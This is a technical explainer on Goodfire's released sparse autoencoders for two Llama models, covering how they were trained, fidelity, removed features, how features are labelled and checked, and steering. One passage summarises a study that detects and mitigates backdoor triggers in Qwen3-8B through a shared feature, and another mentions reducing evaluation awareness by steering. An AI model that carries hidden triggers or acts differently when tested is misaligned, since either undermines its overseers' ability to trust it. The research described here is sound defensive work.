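# Goodfire's open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B

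## What Goodfire released and how it was trained

In January 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published the weights of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both Llamas are chat models from Meta with freely downloadable weights, and they have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a list of features, many of which people can name. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

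In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a demonstration on an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and described the training method. On 23 December 2024, Goodfire opened Ember, a hosted interface for searching and steering the two newer models, and promised to open-source the SAEs behind it "in the upcoming weeks". The same day, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the larger SAE's features. Goodfire released the weights with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, dated 10 January 2025. By February 2026 the company had deprecated the hosted interface, but the weights can still be downloaded.

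### From the residual stream to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. It has 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. By the later layers, it contains the information the model has computed so far about the token and its context.

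It is usually hard to interpret a neuron in such a model by finding the texts that activate it and asking what they share, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so each concept is a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. Goodfire calls this an intuition with fairly little evidence outside toy models, though it counts the success of SAEs as some support.

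An SAE is an attempt to undo the squeeze. It has two halves. The encoder computes feature activations $h$ from the residual-stream vector $x$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

$W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ is one feature's activation on this token, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction in the residual stream. There are many more features than dimensions, so without some further pressure the network could copy $x$ across in countless uninformative ways. The training loss supplies the pressure:

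$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations times a constant $\beta$, so any increase in activation raises the penalty.

As a small example, consider a residual stream of two numbers and a dictionary of three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For a token with $x = (3, 4)$, suppose the encoder computes $-1.5$, $-1.0$ and $4.5$ for the three features. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving $h = (0, 0, 4.5)$, and the decoder returns $4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6)$. This differs from $x$ by $(0.3, 0.4)$, a squared error of 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is $0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75$. Using the other two features at strengths 3 and 4 would reproduce $x$ exactly but give a loss of 7, so training favours the single feature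 that fits the token.

Even the perfect one-feature answer, an activation of 5, would have a loss of 5, which is more than 4.75. The penalty therefore makes activations slightly smaller than their true size. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it is one reason an SAE trained with an L1 penalty never reconstructs its input exactly.

### The two SAEs

| | 8B SAE | 70B SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
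| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Residual-stream dimensions | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Features in the dictionary | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Expansion factor (features ÷ dimensions) | 16 | 8 |
| L0 (average features active per token) | 91 | 121 |
| Training data | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License |

The information on layers, L0 values, training data and licences comes from Goodfire's model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The cards do not give the dictionary width, but researchers who have used the SAEs do. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an expansion factor of 16 and 65,536 features for the 8B SAE. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports 65,536 features for the 70B SAE.

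The weights file in Goodfire's repository *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is listed as 4.3 GB in 32-bit format, which matches an encoder and a decoder of 8,192 × 65,536 numbers each. Together they contain 1,073,741,824 numbers, which take up 4.29 billion bytes at four bytes each, and the offsets add well under a megabyte. The repository also has a readme and a 480-byte configuration file, but no training code.

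### The training recipe

Goodfire fully described its training method only once, in the September 2024 post, for the Llama-3-8B SAE, which was also at layer 19. McGrath and colleagues call the later method "broadly consistent" with that one but don't elaborate. The details below therefore describe the older method.

To collect training data, Goodfire ran conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of one million real chats with chatbots, through the model and recorded the layer-19 vector for every token. The pipeline gathered these vectors in a buffer, shuffled them once the buffer was full, wrote them to disk and later loaded them for training. Without shuffling, the SAE would be trained on long runs of similar vectors, because neighbouring tokens in a conversation have similar ones.

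Goodfire kept a plain ReLU encoder, although newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU scored better on some proxy measures. The team worried that those designs produce some features that are active on a very large share of tokens, and it did not want to delay its first release to investigate this concern.

Most other settings came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from that April. Anthropic changed the L1 penalty so that it multiplies each activation by the length of that feature's decoder direction. In the toy example, halving the activation to 2.25 and doubling the direction to $(1.2, 1.6)$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the plain penalty from 4.5 to 2.25. Multiplying by the direction's length, now 2, brings the penalty back to 4.5, so this rescaling no longer reduces it. Anthropic considered this the most important of its changes.

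The notes also call for scaling the data so that the average length of an input vector equals the square root of its dimension and a given penalty means the same thing for models of different sizes. The penalty rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. The defaults are the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00005 that falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, and 200,000 steps. With these settings, Anthropic found that fewer than 1% of features ended up dead, meaning that they had not activated once in 10 million samples. Goodfire adopted the settings except for the penalty weight, which it tuned itself.

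When choosing the training text, Goodfire tried FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and got interesting features that transferred poorly to chat. It conjectures that many features that meaningfully influence a chat model's behaviour appear on special tokens, the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. A feature for "answer in this style", for example, might be active only on these markers, which web pages don't contain.

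Mixing chat, instruction and web data gave more diverse features, but far more of them were dead or almost never active. Many of the rest were interpretable but seemed to the team to be poor candidates for steering. Goodfire suspects that features become interpretable before they become useful for steering. With a fixed amount of data, more variety would leave fewer examples for each feature, so training would stop while the decoder directions were still rough. The post presents this explanation as a guess, and the evidence is qualitative. Chat data alone still produced a variety of features. McGrath and colleagues found clusters of biomedical, physics, programming and phonetic features in the 70B SAE, which was trained only on chat.

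Goodfire documents the dataset, layers and L0 values for the two released SAEs, and says in its January announcement that Anthropic's April settings were the "starting point" for the parameterisation. Plain ReLU, the exact loss, the shuffling and the optimiser settings are inferred from the phrase "broadly consistent". These inferences are reasonable, but anyone reimplementing the SAEs should check the activation function against the configuration file and Goodfire's example notebook. Neither the announcement nor the model cards include the final penalty weight or the number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training run exactly.

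### L0 and fidelity

L0 is the average number of features with a non-zero activation on a token. Dividing the two SAEs' L0 values, 91 and 121, by their 65,536 features gives the average feature's frequency, or the share of tokens on which it is active, as about 0.0014 and 0.0018. According to *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024), the original text of the September post, Goodfire's chief scientist regards a distribution of feature frequencies with a single peak around 0.001 as healthy. Both averages are near that value, but an average cannot show the shape of a distribution.

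L0 is also a weak guide to quality. Many researchers believe that a lower L0 means more interpretable features, but McGrath had not found this particularly accurate below about 100. L0 counts every activation, however faint, so noise inflates it. In one case at Anthropic, training twice as long with half the features cut L0 by 30% but changed reconstruction error by less than 1%. The 8B SAE's lower L0 (91, compared with 121 for the 70B SAE) therefore doesn't mean it is the better of the two.

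Fidelity is a measure of what the reconstruction costs the model. It compares the model's log-loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next, under three conditions:

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x) - l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x) - l(x)}$$

Here $l$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $l_{SAE}$ the loss with the SAE's output in place of the real residual stream, and $l_{ablated}$ the loss with zeros in its place. If the three values are 2.0, 2.2 and 10.0, fidelity is $0.2 \div 8.0 = 0.025$. Despite the name, 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as replacing the residual stream with zeros. Most papers report one minus this ratio, under names such as "loss recovered" or, in *VASAE* (2026), "CE recovery". On that scale, the same SAE would score 0.975 and 1 would be perfect.

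A score of 97.5% is less impressive than it looks, because zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers computed and almost any sensible reconstruction does much better. Small rises in loss also matter because, as McGrath points out, loss falls as a power law in training compute, $l \propto C^{-\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would put the model level with one trained on about a seventh of the compute. He adds that fidelity is noisy, and slow to compute because it takes three runs of the model, but useful for catching bugs in training.

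Before release, Goodfire evaluated both SAEs for fidelity and used a language model to judge steering quality, but it published neither set of scores. The model cards give only L0. No one else appears to have published a fidelity or reconstruction figure for either SAE, even though both are in regular use.

The closest comparison is with other SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, reported in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026). Averaged over all layers, on held-out samples of their own training mix, those SAEs explain 77.6% of the variance in the activations and recover 98.3% of the loss, with an L0 of about 69. Next-token prediction therefore barely suffers, despite the unexplained variance. Goodfire's SAEs could be better or worse. McGrath and colleagues say only that theirs, like all current SAEs, capture a fraction of the model's computation, and that nobody yet knows whether this is a limit of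 the architecture or has a more mundane cause.

### Steering against classification

Better reconstruction was one of Goodfire's aims, but it may conflict with steering, which means changing a model's output by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. In the experience of McGrath and colleagues, SAEs work best for steering when they are narrower and sparser than usual and placed around the middle of the model. Classification, which uses feature activations to sort texts, probably benefits from wider SAEs placed early or late in the model, depending on the task.

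The two released SAEs are somewhat better suited to steering than to detection. Both sit about 60% of the way through their models, and each has 65,536 features. That is a modest number, as Anthropic had already trained SAEs with several million features by April 2024. A researcher who wants to detect a fine distinction may find that no feature matches it.

Goodfire gives no measurements for the trade-off, so it is best treated as a practitioner's rule of thumb. In the same post, Goodfire suggests two methods to address the trade-off. Crosscoders learn one set of features across several layers, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that a user can choose how much detail to decode.

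### The removed features

Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in the 70B SAE, according to McGrath and colleagues. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAEs had learned from the real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The team did not think that open SAEs for models of this class would meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons. It acknowledged that the complete SAEs have research uses, and the model cards invite safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

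Both percentages include dead features, and Goodfire does not break them down. Harmful content alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them, since both SAEs were trained on the same chats. Either the 8B SAE had many more dead features or the filtering differed. If the 30% applies to the full dictionary, the 8B SAE has roughly 45,900 working features, not the 65,536 that papers usually quote.

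Jiang and colleagues found 61,521 labels for the 70B SAE, which are short descriptions of features written by a language model. The remaining 4,015 features, or 6.1% of the dictionary, have no label, and the researchers suggest that the removals may explain this. But removing 3.5% of the features would account for only about 2,300 of the missing labels, and Goodfire has not explained the other 1,700 or so.

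Removing features did not shrink the file. The 70B SAE takes up about 4.3 GB, but would take up about 4.1 GB without the 3.5% of its features that were removed, so their slots seem to still be there, presumably with the weights blanked out. Feature numbers therefore still run from 0 to 65,535, though some no longer correspond to a feature. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, number 44875 of the 70B SAE has no label and no known activations across 10,000 sample prompts of 128 tokens each. It could be a removed feature, a dead one or one that activates very rarely; the page does not show which. If someone searches these SAEs for signs of violent or criminal content and finds nothing, that is weak evidence about the model, because Goodfire may have deleted the feature that would have responded.

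## Finding a feature and checking what it means

The weight files don't describe what each feature means. Feature 65234, for example, is one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder, so a researcher needs somewhere to run the SAE and a set of labels to search. At release, model cards such as the one for Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* referred users to Ember for the labels. Ember has since been deprecated, so researchers can now either run the weights locally or use Neuronpedia.

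### Where to run the SAEs

Neuronpedia hosts the 70B SAE. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* dates the release to February 2025, but most of the tools came that autumn. In November, the site's newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced labels, a page for each feature, and inference, which lets users run their own text through the model and see the activations. One inference request can carry four prompts of up to 256 tokens each and returns either the activations of a chosen feature or a list of the most active features. Steering followed on 22 November.

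The examples on the feature pages come from 10,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts totaling 1.28 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has about 128 examples in that sample, but one active on one token in a million may have none. The SAE's training data came from the same dataset, so the examples also don't show how a feature behaves on other kinds of text, such as legal contracts.

Neuronpedia hosts Goodfire's 70B SAE but doesn't appear to host the 8B one, so users of the 8B SAE have to run it themselves. The usual library for this is SAELens. According to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), version 6.19.0 of 27 October 2025 added support for "goodfire llama 3 SAEs", though the note doesn't specify which ones. Decode Research's *SAELens* explains how to write a loader for any SAE the library doesn't support, and how to feed an SAE activations from other tools such as Hugging Face's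 Transformers. The 8B model is much easier to run at home than the 70B model because, at two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 16 GB of memory instead of about 140 GB.

Layer numbering is easy to get wrong. Goodfire originally named the 70B weights file after "model.layers.50", and Transformers counts layers from 0, so the SAE reads the output of the 51st layer. In the list of hidden states that Transformers returns, entry 0 is the input to the first layer, so the SAE needs entry 51. An SAE attached to the wrong layer still produces feature activations. A quick way to check the layer is to count the active features per token on ordinary chat text. The average should be near 121 for the 70B SAE and 91 for the 8B.

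### Other SAEs for the same models

Each Goodfire SAE covers a single layer. Anyone who wants to follow a concept through the 8B model needs a different set.

| SAEs | Model | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 65,536 | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Arditi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | 131,072 (layer 19) | The Pile |
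| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | all 32 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama |

Andy Arditi trained the seven-layer set, and Neuronpedia offers inference and steering for it. His layer-19 SAE is twice as wide as Goodfire's. Neuronpedia lists that SAE's training text as the Pile, a collection of mostly non-chat documents.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 SAEs trained on the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to chat. There are SAEs at four points in each layer, including the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, so they are well suited to studying which component computes something. They are a weaker choice for studying chat behaviour because their training data, SlimPajama, consists of web pages, code and books, without the turn markers on which Goodfire expects many style features to appear. The researchers also left the markers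 for the start and end of a text out of the training data.

For the 70B model there is little to choose between, since Goodfire's SAE is the only one that Neuronpedia lists.

### Searching by label

The quickest way to find a feature is to search Neuronpedia's labels for a word. The search misses features whose labels are wrong or use different words, features with no label, such as number 978 on Neuronpedia, and features that Goodfire removed. Jiang and colleagues reused existing labels for the 70B SAE but rewrote some of them. The 8B SAE seems to have no public label search now that Ember is gone.

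Starting from a sentence that should activate the feature often works better. Neuronpedia's *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* has one search that runs a text through the model and lists the most active features, and another that ranks them token by token. The second search has an adjustable density threshold, set to 0.75% by default, because features that are active on a large share of all tokens would otherwise take up the top of every list.

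### Contrasting two sets of texts

A more systematic method needs no labels. The researcher collects texts that show some property (set $A$) and similar texts that don't (set $B$), runs both through the model, and calculates for each feature $i$

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} h_i(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} h_i(b)$$

where $h_i(a)$ is the feature's average activation over the tokens of text $a$. The features with the largest differences are the candidates.

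The sets have to match in everything except the property. If the polite emails in $A$ are longer than the rude ones in $B$, the top feature may track length. With 65,536 features, a test that wrongly passes 1% of them will also let through about 655 by chance. Splitting the texts in half and keeping only the features that rank high in both halves removes most of these. Ranking by raw difference also favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 12.0 on $A$ and 9.5 on $B$ outranks one that averages 2.0 and 0.1, although the second separates the sets far better.

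Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used a variant that compares two models on the same text. One model was clean and the other had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, they took the ten features that shifted most for each of three backdoors and kept the five that recurred. Suppressing one of these, feature 40485, cut the success rate of the three attacks by at most 16%. Amplifying it on clean prompts produced the three target behaviours 36% to 100% of the time. A large difference between two sets is therefore a reason to test a feature, but it does little to predict the result.

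### Gradient attribution

Contrast finds features that accompany a property. Attribution looks for features that push the model towards a particular output. Goodfire built it into its 2024 demonstration, and it starts from one token the model has produced, $\tau_t$, and the score

$$\mathcal{L}_{attrib} = \pi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}) - \bar{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the token's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability), $\tau_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the mean logit over the vocabulary. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this score for every feature at every position, which is how fast the score would change if that feature's activation rose slightly there. Goodfire sums each feature's gradients over all positions and shows the features with the highest totals. Taking the maximum over positions, or showing each position separately, was much less reliable.

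Subtracting the mean keeps out features that raise the logits of many or all tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, and it outputs "yes". Three features would then have these gradients under three possible scores:

| Effect of one unit of the feature | Logit of "yes" | Logit minus mean | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all 100 logits by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
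| Raises only "yes" by 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Lowers only "no" by 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

A feature that raises every logit equally changes no probabilities, yet the plain logit ranks it equal to the feature that favours "yes". The log-probability avoids this mistake but mixes features that promote "yes" with features that suppress the competing token, which Goodfire found confusing to interpret. Only the score with the mean subtracted singles out the feature in the middle row.

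Goodfire also got interesting results from the gradient of the difference between two tokens' logits, but left it out of the demonstration because it complicated the interface. Someone running the SAE locally can easily use it, for instance to investigate why the model wrote "yes" and not "no". In all these versions, the gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it may mislead about a large one. The formula also leaves out the feature's current activation, so a feature can score high while it is inactive on the text. Such a feature may be a good candidate for steering, but it can't explain what the model just did.

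### How Goodfire and Neuronpedia write labels

For each working feature of the Llama-3-8B SAE, Goodfire collected examples, usually the token on which the feature was active and the text before it, and asked Claude what they had in common. Goodfire drew the examples from the whole range of activation levels, while many other pipelines use only the strongest. For *Llama Scope*, GPT-4o read each feature's 20 most activating contexts, described the feature and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. About 10% of features showed no discernible pattern, but the researchers warn that their ratings may not hold for weak activations. For example, a feature's top 20 examples can all be about French cooking even though it responds to food in general when it is weakly active.

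Goodfire then scored the labels. A language model received a label and two samples, only one of which activated the feature, and had to pick that one. The label's score is the share of correct picks, and random guessing gives 50%. The test mildly penalises features that respond to several unrelated things, since a label that covers only one of them doesn't help the model recognise samples of the others.

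Most distractors are easy to rule out because a random text rarely resembles the real example, so Goodfire added a harder test. It found the ten labels closest in meaning to a feature's own, then gave the model the feature's label with one true example and three distractors from the features with those similar labels. Ten rounds of this test whether the model can use the label to distinguish the feature from similar ones. Guessing gets 2.5 rounds right on average, and five or more about 8% of the time, so a middling score for a single feature is weak evidence about its label. Goodfire concluded that its labels could distinguish similar features. It reported both tests for the Llama-3-8B SAE, and the released SAEs may do better or worse.

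Neuronpedia's labels for the 70B SAE come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and a different method. According to one Neuronpedia entry, the model receives the tokens and texts with the highest activations, the tokens that follow, and the output tokens that the feature promotes. The label entries show no scores. Because the methods differ, the same feature can have one label from Ember and another from Neuronpedia, so a label quoted in a paper is hard to check unless the paper also gives the feature number and the label's source.

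### The feature map

A feature's neighbours are often as informative as its label. McGrath and colleagues published an interactive map of the 70B SAE's features, made with UMAP, a method that projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep similar items together. Besides clusters for subjects, they found one for cognitive biases and one for several abstractions about names, such as placeholders, citations and name prefixes.

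Features for special formatting tokens, and for boilerplate such as the knowledge cutoff date, lie apart from most other features. The team offers two explanations. One is that special tokens often have very large residual-stream vectors, so their features may also be large and lie far from the rest. The other is that the model and the SAE may have memorised text that recurs in every chat and stored it differently.

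Behaviour features often come in groups of slightly different features, but the team had not verified that the features in a group have distinct effects. Changing either of two neighbouring features may have the same effect, even if their labels differ.

### How labels fail

The features that matter most for steering tend to have the worst labels. Goodfire found that many of the most influential ones are active on special tokens, punctuation and other turning points in a response. Claude usually labelled these as features for the token itself. For example, a feature that is active on the full stop before a refusal and encodes that a refusal is coming might be labelled "full stops".

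Duplicate features, which Goodfire calls "echo" features, are also common. The L1 penalty does nothing to prevent them, because two features at activation ½ incur the same penalty as one at 1. When one copy is inactive, another may be carrying the information.

Other failures are easy to see on Neuronpedia. The table gives one good label followed by three poor or doubtful ones.

| Feature | Label | Tokens it promotes most | Share of tokens on which it is active |
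|---|---|---|---|
| 65234 | "mapping" | mapping, Mapping, mappings | 0.237% |
| 45033 | "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" | em, bery | 0.158% |
| 44297 | "ID fields in data structures" | mostly spaces, tabs and line breaks | 0.020% |
| 29834 | several hundred words of Gemini's reasoning | fully, s, thought | 0.010% |

Neuronpedia finds a feature's promoted tokens by comparing its direction directly with the output layer. This skips the 29 layers in between, so the tokens are only a rough guide to the feature's effect. For the "mapping" feature, the promoted tokens match the label, and the top score is 0.62. For feature 45033, the top score is only 0.14, and the label is a list of four words. All four have a "b" inside them, and the promoted tokens include "bery" and "bers", so this may be one of the character-level features on Goodfire's map. Testing the feature on a few made-up words with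 a "b" inside them would settle whether it is.

Neuronpedia's label for feature 44297 may accurately describe where the feature is active, while the tokens it promotes reflect what comes next, such as the space after an ID field. Increasing the feature's activation to get more ID fields might produce blank space instead.

The Neuronpedia label for feature 29834 mistakenly includes Gemini's reasoning. This text mentions planning, decision-making and internal monologue, so a search for any of these could return the feature. But several of the texts that activate it most strongly contain a stock instruction for AI agents, "Thought: you should always think about what to do", so the feature may respond to little more than the word "thought".

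### Checking a feature

Before relying on a feature, a researcher can run through these checks. The first three need only Neuronpedia for the 70B SAE.

1. Read examples from strong, medium and weak activations, and note how often the feature is active. If the pattern holds only at the top, treat weak activations as noise or narrow the label.
2. Write about 20 new texts that should activate the feature and 20 near misses that shouldn't. For "mapping", the first group should include passages that describe a mapping without using the word, and the second should use "map" in other senses. Even if none of the 20 near misses activates the feature, its true error rate on such texts could be as high as 14%.
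3. Run the same texts on the features with the most similar directions, which Neuronpedia lists by cosine similarity. Treat any that respond alike as a group.
4. Lower the feature and raise it, and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Do the same with a few random features at the same strength, since a big enough push in any direction will change the text.

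## Steering a model with a feature

Lowering and raising a feature to check its label is already a simple form of steering.

### The intervention

Replacing the residual stream $x$ with the SAE's output would disturb the model even if nobody touched a feature. Goodfire avoids this by keeping the reconstruction error $\epsilon$ as a separate term:

$$x = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

The tool changes one feature's activation from $h_i$ to $\tilde{h}_i$, decodes the altered list $\tilde{h}$, adds the same error back and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

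$$\tilde{x} = W_{dec}\,\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the offset, the error and every feature that stayed the same. If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, what remains is

$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde{h}_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

Steering with a feature therefore amounts to adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream.

In the earlier training example, $x = (3, 4)$, the third feature has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activation 4.5, and the error is $(0.3, 0.4)$. Raising the activation to 6 changes the decoder's output to $(3.6, 4.8)$, and adding the error gives $(3.9, 5.2)$. The shortcut gives the same result by adding $1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2)$ to $(3, 4)$. Without the error term, even an unsteered run would continue from $(2.7, 3.6)$ instead of $(3, 4)$.

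### Setting, adding and ablating

Tools set the feature's new value in different ways. The table shows how far four common operations move the model's activations along the feature's direction, on a token where the feature is at 4.5 and on one where it is inactive.

| Operation | New activation | Push at 4.5 | Push at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 6 | 6 | +1.5 | +6 |
| Add 2 | $h_i + 2$ | +2 | +2 |
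| Ablate | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Add 2 × the current activation | $3h_i$ | +9 | 0 |

Setting a feature to a fixed value changes the model's activations most where the feature was inactive. Adding a fixed amount doesn't require the encoder, since the change is the same on every token. Ablation and scaling change nothing where the feature is inactive.

Goodfire's 2024 demonstration let users set a feature's value between $-h_{max}$ and $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the examples collected for labelling. The encoder can't produce a negative activation, but Goodfire allowed negative settings to block a feature. These settings do more than ablation, because they push the model in the opposite direction even on tokens where the feature was inactive.

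A strength of 0.5 can thus mean different things. For a feature with an $h_{max}$ of 8, steering at half the maximum adds 4 on an inactive token, eight times as much as adding a raw 0.5. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a coefficient that multiplies the feature's own output, as in the last row, so a coefficient of 2 triples an activation. Decoder directions can also differ in length, so the same number can produce a larger push for one feature than for another. The length of the added vector as a share of the residual stream's length is a more comparable measure.

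### Strength and side effects

McGrath and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. At strength 0.4, traces of pirate speech first appeared. Near 0.5, the style shifted fully and the rating jumped. At 0.6, most facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. By 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model gave far more ordinary quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still rated the answer highly.

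Nobody had asked Claude to check the facts. An evaluation of steering needs separate scores for the intended behaviour, coherence and accuracy. People also need to read some of the outputs, since a judge model may overlook other problems too. The demonstration covers one feature and one question, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for a search but not a default. McGrath and colleagues don't know how steering damages factual recall.

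Steering with other SAEs has had similar drawbacks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. Steering may degrade the 70B model less than smaller ones. According to *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, output stayed much more coherent at high steering strengths with Goodfire's 70B SAE than with Gemma 3 27B, though this is an anecdotal comparison of different models and SAEs.

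Ronge and colleagues found steering fragile on Llama 3.1 8B, but they used the Llama Scope SAEs, not Goodfire's. With a coffee feature at layer 18, a coefficient of 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features needed coefficients of 10 or 15. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering in late layers had little effect. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and with a coefficient of −20 the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". These examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Both of Goodfire's SAEs are nearer the middle layers, where Ronge and colleagues had the best results, but the steering strength still needs tuning for each feature.

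### Turning a behaviour off

With the Llama-3-8B SAE, Goodfire found that raising a single feature was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, even if the feature had near-duplicates. Preventing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. Goodfire suggests this may be due to self-repair, in which later layers may restore a missing contribution, whereas they may amplify an added one. If ablating one feature changes nothing, the model may still depend on what it encodes, so the next step is to lower its near-duplicates too.

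Goodfire also noticed that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectures that a model can build up one concept over several layers. An SAE in the middle of those layers would then capture only part of the concept's direction, and steering with it would not change the part that later layers add. Goodfire gives no counts for either observation.

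### Recovery during steering

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes abandons a steered answer and starts again. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers steered answers to 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet, using features unrelated to each question. To keep the features off-topic, they excluded the 100 that were most active on normal answers to the question. They also dropped features with abstract labels, because a model is less likely to detect drift towards an abstract topic such as diplomatic refusals than towards a concrete one such as Hawaiian tourism.

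The intervention added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every generated token. Since features differ in sensitivity, the researchers tuned the strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly restarted, with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". In one case, the model was asked about calculating probability while being steered with a feature about body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, announced a mistake and then explained probability. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second.

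The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its score in 3.8%, so about half the restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B, steered with Goodfire's SAE, and three Gemma 2 models each recovered in under 1% of responses. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures exclude silent recoveries.

Reading the off-topic text seems to be enough for a model to notice the error, without any special access to its internal state. When the researchers gave an unsteered 70B model the opening of an off-topic steered answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering therefore interferes with correction.

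On-topic context accounts for roughly half the gain in score after the restart. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The rest of the gain may come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal mechanism, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The 70B model's restart rate rose to 31.7% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. Fine-tuning the 8B model on synthetic self-corrections also produced more restarts, but the share that helped stayed about the same. Anyone steering the 70B model should read whole responses, because an effect that appears in the opening can disappear later.

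To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues used Ember's contrast search to find 26 features whose activation differed between matching and mismatched question-answer pairs. Ablating all 26 cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features of similar frequency and size did not reduce either rate (7.9% and 4.2%). The set is mixed, though, since about half of the 26 features were equally or less active on off-topic text, and one is labeled "Technical term definition transitions".

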